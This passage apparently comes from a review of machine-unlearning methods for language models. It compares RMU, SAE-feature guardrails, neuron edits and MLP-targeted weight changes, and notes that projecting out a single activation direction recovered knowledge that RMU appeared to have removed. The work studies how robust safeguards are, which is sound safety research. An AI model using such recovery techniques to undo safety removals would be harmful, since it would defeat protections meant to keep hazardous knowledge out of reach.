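Changing the weights may not erase the knowledge either. Farrell and colleagues cite Arditi and Chughtai (2024), who projected a single direction out of the model's activations and recovered a significant part of the knowledge that RMU had seemed to remove. RMU had apparently blocked access to some of the knowledge without erasing it.

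*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the MLP layers where a model first looks up a fact, rather than the later parts that turn it into an answer. If the fact still enters the residual stream, someone may find another way to extract it. Developers therefore have a reason to choose where in the computation to intervene as well as which unit to target, but given the findings of Hase and colleagues, they should test whether the choice of location helps.

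None of these studies removed the same ability through SAE features, neurons and weights and then retrained each model for the same number of steps. Until someone does, the choice depends partly on who will have access to the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep a feature-based guardrail switched on and adjust it when it fails. A company that publishes the weights has to change the weights, though SAE features may still help it choose which changes to make.
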